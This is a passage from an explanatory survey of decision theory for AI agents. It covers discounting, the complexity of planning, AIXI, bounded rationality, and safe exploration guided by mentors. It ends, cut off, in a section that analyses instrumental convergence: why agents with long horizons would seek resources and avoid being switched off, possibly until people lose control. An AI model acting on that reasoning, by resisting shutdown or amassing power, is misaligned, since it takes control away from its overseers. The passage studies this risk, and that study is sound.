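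Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, make hyperbolic discounting time-consistent by measuring every delay from the start of the run. A hyperbolic curve is a mixture of geometric ones, so their program learns values under several discount factors and combines them. An earlier method (Fedus and colleagues, 2019) used the same mixture at every step, as if the run had just begun. Moghimi and colleagues shift the mixture towards the higher discount factors as the run goes on, so the agent becomes more patient, as its original preferences require. If discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99 start with equal weight, the share of 0.5 falls to about 0.1% after ten steps.

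The comparison covered 50 Atari video games, with three random seeds each. The agents trained for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount. The time-consistent agent did better in 39 games. Its median improvement was 18% and its mean was 40%, so some games had much larger gains than others. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that also received the time as an input, which suggests that knowing the time doesn't explain the result.

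These experiments support time consistency for agents that already use hyperbolic discounting. The main comparison doesn't test whether hyperbolic discounting is better than geometric discounting, and Moghimi and colleagues consider geometric discounting adequate when long tasks need strong regularization to keep learning stable. In endless tasks, the hyperbolic discount factor for each further step of delay approaches 1, so the usual guarantee that Bellman updates converge no longer holds. Moghimi and colleagues propose capping that factor below 1, which makes the discounting hyperbolic at first and geometric later.

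## What unlimited computation assumes, and planning without it

Bounded rewards and shrinking weights can guarantee that a best plan exists, but not that an agent can find it. The computation needed to find it depends on whether the task's length is limited and whether the agent can see what state it is in.

### How hard planning is

Complexity theorists measure difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. In this table, "limited" means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length.

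| Planning problem | Limited number of steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with every state listed | P-complete | P-complete |
| Classical planning | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP described by features | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
| Partially observed MDP (POMDP) with every state listed | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

A computer can solve any problem in P in polynomial time, meaning that doubling the length of the problem's description multiplies the time by at most a roughly constant factor. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one that quickly in every case. PSPACE problems need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. EXP-complete problems take exponential time in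 the worst case. No algorithm solves every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) collects the results for problems whose states are listed one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) gives the results for MDPs described by features, like the office robot's. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that classical planning is PSPACE-complete.

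An MDP with listed states stays manageable with no time limit because the agent needs only one action for each state. Describing the states by features makes the description much shorter but leaves just as many states, so choosing an action for each one takes time exponential in the number of features. In classical planning, the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with 50 yes-or-no facts it has fewer than 2^50 steps, or about 10^15. A planner that has searched up to that length without finding a plan can report that none exists.

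When an agent can't see the state, a longer plan can always turn out to be better, because the agent may learn something different each time it receives the same observation.

### Why no algorithm settles the unbounded case

The simplest hard case is an agent that observes nothing useful, so its plan is just a list of actions. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. They adapt a theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a string of symbols once and change state partly by chance. In the planning version, the symbols are actions and accepting the string means reaching the goal.

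Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched one proof of that theorem in 1989, and Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, explains its central trick. Translated into planning, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a fixed program and two counters that can hold any whole number. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether one will halt.
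2. Design a planning problem in which a successful plan must write out a complete record of the machine's run, from the start until it halts. The agent writes a counter value of 7 as seven identical symbols.
3. The environment must check the record. It has finitely many states, so it can check the order of the instructions, but it can't store a counter value of unlimited size. It therefore needs another way to check that a value n in one step matches the value m in the next.
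4. It does this by flipping coins as the agent writes. In two of its games, it wins if n + m coins all come up heads. In a third it needs 2n heads, and in a fourth 2m. If n = m, all four games have the same chance. If not, a win in the third or fourth game is more likely than a win in the first two.
5. The environment also counts n and m in cycles of 1,000, which takes only finitely many states. Any difference that this count misses is at least 1,000, and then a win in the last two games is at least 2^999 times as likely as one in the first two.
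6. Wins are rare. With n = m = 7, each game succeeds once in 16,384 attempts. The agent must therefore write the whole record again and again until the environment has seen enough wins to judge it.

If the machine halts, the agent can repeat the true record often enough to make success almost certain. If the machine never halts, every record contains a mistake and the environment almost certainly rejects it. An algorithm that could determine whether a good plan exists could therefore determine whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

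The full proof needs more layers, because a false record might contain only one mistake among many correct steps. Rote (2024) works through them in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. For any ε > 0, the construction ensures that either some plan succeeds with probability above 1 − ε or every plan succeeds with probability below ε. Accepting a rough answer therefore doesn't make the problem decidable, since even a planner that only had to distinguish a 99% chance of success from a 1% chance would solve the halting problem.

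A planner that tries every list of actions in order of length will eventually find a good plan if one exists. If none exists, it will search forever, because no formula gives a length after which it can safely stop.

Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) shows that the question is undecidable even for a single automaton with 7 states and 5 symbols. In planning terms, the world is fixed, with 7 hidden states and 5 actions, and only the probabilities of the starting states vary from problem to problem.

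### What discounting makes computable

Madani and colleagues extend the result to POMDPs with total, average and discounted reward. If rewards are discounted and bounded, however, a planner that looks far enough ahead can find a policy whose value is within any chosen distance of the best possible.

Only the exact comparison of the best value with a threshold remains undecidable. If the threshold is 60 and the planner has narrowed the best value to between 62 and 63, the comparison is settled. But if the best value is exactly 60, the range will always include values on both sides of 60, and the planner may never finish. This hardly matters for most purposes, since few designers care whether a policy is worth 60 or 60.0001.

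The amount of computation required matters more than computability alone. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the planner has to look 458 steps ahead to leave out only 1% of the total discount weight. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4^458 histories of that length, or about 10^276. Practical planners avoid listing them all, but a computable calculation may still take too long for a real computer to finish.

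Limiting the agent to finite memory can make a different kind of question decidable. In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) study goals that concern an endless run, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Any controller that someone can build has finite memory. An algorithm can determine in exponential time whether such a controller can succeed with probability 1, but whether one can succeed with probability at least 0.9 is still undecidable. If success with probability 1 is possible, 2^(3dn) memory states are enough, where n is the number of states in the world and d measures how complicated the goal is. For n = 10 and d = 2, that is about 10^18 memory states.

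### Checking that an agent stays safe

Madani and colleagues also include staying out of dangerous states forever among their undecidable planning problems. The problem is easier without probabilities. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability* studies plans that must keep a property true through an endless series of actions, whatever happens. The agent only has to remember the set of states it could be in. The number of these sets is finite (1,023 for 10 states), so a planner can go through them all.

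Checking an existing agent is a different task from searching for a safe plan. Suppose the agent is a program with unlimited memory that runs another computation and takes a forbidden action if that computation ever ends. Anyone who could check every such agent over an unlimited run could solve the halting problem. Over 1,000 steps, with a time limit on each step, a checker can in principle go through every possible series of observations, but with two possible observations at each step there are about 10^301 of them.

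An agent that runs forever can still be verified if its memory is fixed, the world is finite, and the verifier has a correct model of that world. The agent's memory and the world together form a system with finitely many states, and solving a set of linear equations gives the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. But an agent with only 100 bits of memory already has about 10^30 memory states. Real agents have finite memory, so undecidability is a weaker objection to verifying them than it first appears. The practical obstacles are the size of the system and the lack of a correct model, and a time limit on the run doesn't by itself make verification feasible.

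### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computation that doesn't know what world it is in. At each step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. With a lifetime of m steps, it chooses the action a_t that maximizes

Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m)

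In words, AIXI goes through every course that its actions and percepts could take up to step m. It multiplies the total reward of each course by its probability ξ, and it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. The probability ξ is a weighted average over possible environments ν:

ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e ‖ a)

Here ν(e ‖ a) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e in response to the actions a. The average covers, roughly, every environment a computer program can describe, and the weights w_ν favour those with short programs. AIXI learns because environments that gave its past percepts a low probability have less influence on its later choices.

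Two environments are enough to show the effect in the building example. In one, with a weight of 3/4, the equipment earns 2 units a step. In the other, with a weight of 1/4, it earns 1, the same as working by hand. Building first then has an expected total of 1.75(m − 100), which is better than working by hand throughout only if m exceeds about 233, compared with 200 when the agent is sure the equipment works.

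AIXI's lifetime m is its objective horizon. A designer can make this horizon infinite by using discount weights with a finite sum and letting m grow without limit.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a computer could run AIXI, a program could simulate it and give a reward of 0 while AIXI did what the simulation predicted, then a reward of 1 forever once it did anything else. This program is one of the environments in AIXI's average, with some weight w. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing to act as it had, while deviating would be worth at least w. It would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program could predict its actions.

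Leike and Hutter then ask whether AIXI is at least limit computable. A program limit-computes a quantity if its successive answers converge to the right value, even though nobody can tell when they are close enough. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent that isn't even limit computable is useless as a guide to practical research. Infinite-horizon AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit computable for two reasons.

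If two actions are tied in value, a program can improve its estimates forever without learning whether the values are equal or differ slightly. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε avoids this problem, because it only has to estimate the values closely enough that the action with the highest estimate is within ε of the best.

The other reason is that some of the programs in the average stop producing percepts, as though the world had ended. The original definition counts rewards only if the world continues forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever. The definition values the first at 0, so AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world continues. This also helps the calculation because rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only add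 to the total.

With both changes, some limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon comes within ε of the highest expected reward, but it still isn't computable. If the environment is known and computable, however, an ordinary program can find a policy within ε of the best, even with an infinite discounted horizon. So AIXI is incomputable because it considers every possible program, and shortening its horizon would not make it computable.

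*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a related agent that doesn't simulate its environment. For each available action, the agent predicts its own total discounted reward over the next H steps, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It can check a prediction only after H steps, so a longer horizon delays its learning. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's shortfall from the best policy eventually stays within a chosen ε if the true predictor is among those it considers. They suggest meeting this condition with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The general theory is therefore an idealization, though they also tested a computable approximation.

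### Solving a problem without limits first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made unlimited computation part of its method in its early research agenda, from about 2014. It reasoned that if nobody can say how to solve a problem even with an infinitely fast computer, then our understanding of the problem lacks something that faster computers won't provide. In the standard example, chess, Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play, decades before a computer beat the world champion.

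Leike and Hutter similarly argue that infinite computation would make chess, go and backgammon trivial, but that driving a car or babysitting a nephew would still seem difficult. Faster computation also wouldn't resolve the paradox in which each agent leaves a button for its successor to press, because the fault lies in the rule for trusting successors.

The approach is older than AI safety. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace it to John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who wanted researchers to work out what a program could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. They think he was probably right for the field's early years. But they doubt that a design that assumes unlimited computation is a good starting point for one with limited computation, since the best program for a real machine may not resemble a sped-up version of the ideal. They admit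 they haven't proved this.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, limits on computation can change the answer completely. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play a known number of rounds. Defecting is best in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't secure later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. For players with unlimited computation, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium. Abraham Neyman proved that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are finite automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

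Assuming unlimited computation is most justified when studying what an agent's goal implies, such as whether a best plan exists or whether a reward makes the agent avoid its target. Conclusions about behaviour need more care, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, because a limited agent doesn't necessarily approximate what an unlimited agent would do. Each such conclusion needs its own argument for why it carries over to limited agents.

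### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards a designer might aim for. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, given what it has observed. Since choosing takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. One example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. Much of the planning theory in the table above aims for this standard.

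Metalevel rationality accounts for the time and computation that thinking takes. For each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of calculations and action, where the calculations must produce the action. A chess program with one minute for a move would examine the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in that minute. However, working out which lines to examine also takes time and can be harder than choosing the move.

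Bounded optimality applies to the whole program instead of single decisions. If a machine M can run the programs in a set L_M, the bounded-optimal program for an environment E is

l* = the program l in L_M with the highest value V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best. The endless improvements of the stopping problem can't occur at this level. Finding the best program may be very hard, but the designer does that work before the agent runs, so it doesn't use up the agent's time.

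Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if it can match the best program on sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

This weaker standard suits an agent that doesn't know its deadline. A planner that needs to know its time budget in advance can run with a budget of 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the latest finished plan. Whenever the deadline comes after the first second, the latest finished run had a budget of more than a quarter of the elapsed time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

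### When to stop thinking

A planner whose answers can improve the longer it runs has to decide when to stop. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) separates the value of a better decision from what is lost in computing it. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program gains from more accurate advice but loses if the patient has to wait. A rough method can therefore have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even when its answer is known to be worse.

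Suppose that a plan's quality after t seconds of thinking is 1 − e^(−t/10), and that each second costs 0.02.

| Seconds of thinking | Plan quality | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

At time t, quality is rising by 0.1e^(−t/10) per second. Thinking is worthwhile as long as this rate exceeds 0.02, so the agent should stop at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds. By then the plan has reached 80% of the highest possible quality. Thinking for 50 seconds would produce a nearly perfect plan but leave the agent slightly worse off than if it hadn't thought at all.

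If each second of thinking reduces the agent's payoff by c, the agent should stop after 10 ln(0.1/c) seconds. If c is 0.1 or more, it shouldn't think at all. Halving c from 0.02 to 0.01 adds only about 7 seconds. If c is zero, there is no best time to stop, because quality keeps rising and never reaches 1. This is the stopping problem again, and an agent that assumes c is zero can face it without any unusual reward.

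With a faster machine, an agent can spend less time thinking and still do more computation. At twice the speed, quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/5), and the agent should stop after about 11.5 seconds, having done as much computation as the slower machine would do in 23. Its net value rises from 0.48 to 0.67.

An agent that knows only how much the next second of thinking would add can still stop at the right time here, because each second adds less than the one before. Looking only one second ahead fails if progress comes in sudden jumps. Suppose a calculation produces nothing for 20 seconds and then a perfect plan. Thinking for 20 seconds has a net value of 0.6, but the first second alone appears wasted, so the agent gives up immediately, making the same mistake as the 150-step planner that never builds.

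### Stopping a language model's reasoning

How much a language model will gain from further reasoning is unknown, and many attempts end in a wrong answer after a long chain of steps. Discounting the reasoning gives the model no direct incentive to abandon such attempts. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. At any token, the system can stop and hand the question to a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model, for a fixed reward r. It does so as soon as the estimated probability of a correct answer falls below r. To estimate that probability, the researchers trained a small network that reads the model's internal activity at each token. The network added about 10,000 parameters to models with billions.

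Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates, the rule does at least as well as both never stopping and applying the same threshold once, before any reasoning. It isn't always the best possible rule, because it doesn't count the value of waiting for more information. Suppose r is 0.35 and the model's chance of success is 0.3, but the next step will reveal whether the chance is really 0.9 (with probability 1/3) or 0. Stopping, as the rule requires, yields 0.35. Waiting one step and then deciding would be worth 0.9/3 + 0.35 × 2/3, or about 0.53.

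In tests on mathematics problems, the rule outperformed every alternative tested, whatever share of the problems the model abandoned. The largest gains came on OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems. Phi-3, a small model, normally solved 16% of them. When it abandoned 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For a Qwen2.5 model, which normally solved 43%, the figures were 91% and 75%.

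These percentages count only the questions that the model answered. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would answer 10 and get about 6 right, but it would get 16 right if it answered them all. Stopping so often makes sense only if wrong answers are harmful or the fallback is good. Waiting to see part of the reasoning also uses tokens. When the model abandoned 10% of problems, the rule saved between 63% and 86% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt alone. When it abandoned 90%, the rule saved at least 92% as many.

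The rule has no penalty for each token, so a model with a steady 40% chance of success and r = 0.3 would continue however long the answer took. A designer who pays for computation would need to subtract that cost from the value of continuing, as in the 16-second example. The tests covered only two small models, on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. On open-ended work, the system would first need to estimate its chance of success reliably.

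## Learning by trial when some losses are permanent

An agent that doesn't know how its world works can learn by trying things, and with unlimited time it could try everything. This works well unless a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one possible world, an agent earns 1 unit per step while it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it earns 0 forever. In a second possible world, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no basis for its first choice. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that chooses wrongly at the start loses 1,000 units, so one that flips a coin loses 500 on average.

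### Why the usual guarantees need recoverable mistakes

Theorists measure such losses as regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true world minus the learner's. They usually want sublinear regret, meaning that regret per step falls to zero as the run gets longer. For instance, if regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, it might be 100 units over 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 units over a million (0.001 per step). In Kosoy's example, every algorithm has regret of at least half a unit per step in one of the two worlds, however long the run.

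Most proofs of sublinear regret avoid this problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and some assume that it is reset after every episode. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position, so earlier mistakes don't count against it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that no amount of good driving makes up for a crash. Kosoy adds that algorithms with these guarantees for broad classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

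### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality is a forgiving guarantee. A learner that has it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the world from the start would do if it took over from the learner's present position. The gap at each step is the highest discounted value available from that position minus the value of the learner's own policy, with both values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The strong form requires this gap to go to zero with probability 1 in every world in some class, while the weak form requires this only of the average gap over all steps so far.

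Suppose one lever pays 1 unit two thirds of the time and another pays 1 unit one third of the time. An agent that pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies the weak form, because those steps make up a share of the run that shrinks to zero. It fails the strong form, because the gap in expected payoff at those steps never shrinks to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. They also prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world (one that a computer program can describe), even if those worlds involve no chance. The agent must keep trying long runs of apparently bad actions to check whether they lead to a better reward, and each run makes it fall short of the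 best achievable value again.

An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this, because it can keep exploring forever even as its chance of exploring at each step falls toward zero. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore about 10 times in the first 10,000 steps, about 14 times in the first million, and infinitely often in an endless run.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea to design an agent called Inq, which has the strong form of asymptotic optimality in every computable world, including those with random events. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to teach it as much as possible, and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, its chance of exploring falls to zero. By then it can accurately predict the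 results of any course of action of a given length. Inq is not computable, and no computable policy can have the strong form in all computable worlds.

The proof requires a bounded horizon. This means that for any small share of the agent's remaining discount weight, a fixed number of steps ahead must cover all but that share, whatever the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this because its effective horizon never changes. Hutter's weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) fail the condition because their horizon grows as the agent ages. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, the agent must look 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and 990,000 ahead at step 10,000.

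If the horizon keeps growing, the number of steps Inq must predict may grow faster than its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can have the strong form in all computable worlds, but they left the question open. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy has even the weak form when the weights are 1/(k(k + 1)). Their proof doesn't cover agents that act at random, as Inq does.

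### Trying everything, including destruction

The same three researchers then showed how dangerous the guarantee is. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), they prove that if an agent has the strong form in all computable worlds, then every event, including its own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. The argument runs as follows:

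1. Suppose that some recognizable situation keeps recurring, and that after a certain point the agent never again tries a particular course of action there.
2. Some other computable world is identical to the true one, except that the next try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds.
4. In the true world, its value stays below the maximum. In the other world it therefore keeps passing up a better option, and the gap never goes to zero.
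5. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must try every computable course of action, of every finite length, infinitely often in that situation.
6. Now suppose that one of these courses has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

Step 4 relies on the "No Heaven" assumption, which rules out a true world where the agent's value approaches the maximum. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step that matters to it. An agent already getting almost the maximum forever would have nothing to gain by trying anything else. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything even without this assumption.

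An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops having recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is destruction, Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. But destruction could also become inaccessible because someone had made the agent's surroundings safe. The term doesn't fit that case, and the theorem doesn't distinguish it from a loss of ability. For the weak form, Cohen and colleagues prove only that the event happens or that opportunities to cause it become rare.

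The theorem does not apply to agents without the guarantee. AIXI, the ideal agent that averages over all computable worlds, lacks it and may stop exploring. In the 2020 paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should try the second action at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again. It might miss the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but sensibly never tried it.

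No computable policy has the strong form in all computable worlds, so the strong version of the theorem doesn't directly describe any program people could run. It is more useful as a warning to designers that guaranteeing an agent will never miss an improvement also requires the agent to test the options that could destroy it.

### How small risks add up

The theorem also doesn't specify when destruction happens. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t and each exploration has a 1% chance of ruin, ruin is eventually certain, but the chance of it within the first million steps is only about 13%. A constant risk at every step is much worse. If that risk is p, the chance of ruin within T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

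| Steps | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% |

If an agent runs forever, any constant risk of ruin at each step makes ruin certain. To have a chance of surviving forever, the agent must reduce that risk quickly. If the risk at step t is 1/t from step 2 onwards, the chance of surviving to step T is 1/T, which falls to zero as T grows. If the risk is instead 1/t², the chance of surviving forever is 1/2.

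An agent that knows the risk should be more careful when it has more time left. Suppose the equipment in the building example is finished and earns 2 units a step, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of an explosion that ends all earnings. The agent can still work by hand for 1 unit a step without risk. Using the equipment gains 1 unit but risks everything the agent could still earn, so it is worthwhile only if expected future earnings are below 10,000 units. Without discounting, the agent should use the equipment only for about the last 6,900 steps of a finite task, and never in an endless one.

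A learner starts without information about the risks, and it can't estimate the chance of a fatal accident from repeated accidents because the first one ends its learning. Most proposed remedies therefore give it another source of information.

### Asking for help

In Kosoy's method, the agent can act at each step or delegate the step to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state its probability of taking an action that is best in the long run must be above some minimum. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise,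 the agent delegates and learns from what the advisor does.

Kosoy proves that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the bound on the number of delegations grows with (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the effective horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the regret bound to a tenth and raises the delegation bound about tenfold. The agent can also outperform its advisor.

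However, the regret bound for any one hypothesis also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. If there are 1,000 hypotheses and an unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the effective horizon exceeds 10^18 steps. This is a worst case, so the method may work at much shorter horizons. It also requires finitely many states and actions.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent called Mentee, designed for the much wider class of all computable worlds. Mentee resembles Inq but explores only by letting a mentor act. With a bounded horizon, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. In a simulated grid, entering a trap meant a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor, Inq and two other asymptotically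 optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee can still enter a trap when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly predicts that a plan is safe.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The agent learns only by asking what a mentor would do. They prove that, in general, it can't achieve its goal if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks toward zero.

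In the proof, the possible situations are points on a line divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the rest. With 10,000 sections, a wrong action might have an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, the mentor would be certain to survive, while an agent that never asked would be wrong half the time and have about a 4 in a million chance of surviving.

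Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough for the agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent must also be able to apply what it learns to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If an action is safe in one situation, its risk in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended that action.

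The 2025 paper generalizes this method. Over T steps, the agent's safety shortfall relative to the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of questions it asks grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and 530,000 if n = 10. With ten features, cutting the shortfall to a tenth would require a run 10^22 times longer. Plaut and colleagues also extend the result from survival to reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Both the regret per step and the share of steps with a question go to zero as T grows. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and then follows its own path, so the regret includes the full loss from any trap that the agent falls into and the mentor avoids.

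These guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per step, an agent that matches it perfectly has a 99.3% chance of catastrophe over 50,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

### Pessimism about untried actions

A designer can also make the agent reluctant to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter proposed such an agent in 2020. It judges its plans by pessimistic models of the world and sometimes consults a mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as the mentor, but they did not prove how quickly.

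Ebtekar and Cohen's own version is simpler. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. Suppose it earns 0.9 a step and is considering a plan that would forever earn either 1 a step or the worst possible reward. If the worst reward were 0, it would accept up to a 10% chance of getting it. With L = 99, it would accept at most 0.1%.

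When even the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the prediction improves. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, and these takeovers become rarer but longer over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least nearly as well as its best mentor on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

This could take a very long time. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule in the proof, mentors would still control about 70% of steps around step one million, and about 4% around step 10^12. More pessimism weakens the performance guarantee, because the bound grows at least as fast as the square of L. With L = 99 and γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative for at least the first 4 × 10^14 steps. As a variant of AIXI, the agent is also incomputable, so a practical version would have to approximate it.

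The safety guarantee covers events that a short program could recognize. With suitable settings, the agent's own policy never causes such an event unless a mentor has already caused one like it. The mentors only have to act safely themselves and don't need to recognize every dangerous action in advance. But the guarantee doesn't cover harm that only a long program could identify, and it doesn't prevent the agent from repeating an event that a mentor has caused.

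## Why longer horizons can favour acquiring power and resources

An agent with a long future has more to gain from equipment, money and influence, and from making sure that nobody switches it off, even if it doesn't value any of these for their own sake. It also has more to lose from a fatal accident, which is a reason for caution.

### The argument and where the horizon enters

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's version combines a claim about what would help agents with a claim about what they will do, and that predictions of catastrophe need a further claim about how far they will go. With the horizon added, the argument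 runs as follows:

1. Money, equipment, continued operation and similar things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. Acquiring them costs something now and pays later, so they help only if enough of the rewards that count arrive afterwards.
3. Capable agents with long enough horizons will therefore tend to pursue them.
4. Some agents will pursue them so far that people permanently lose control of their future.

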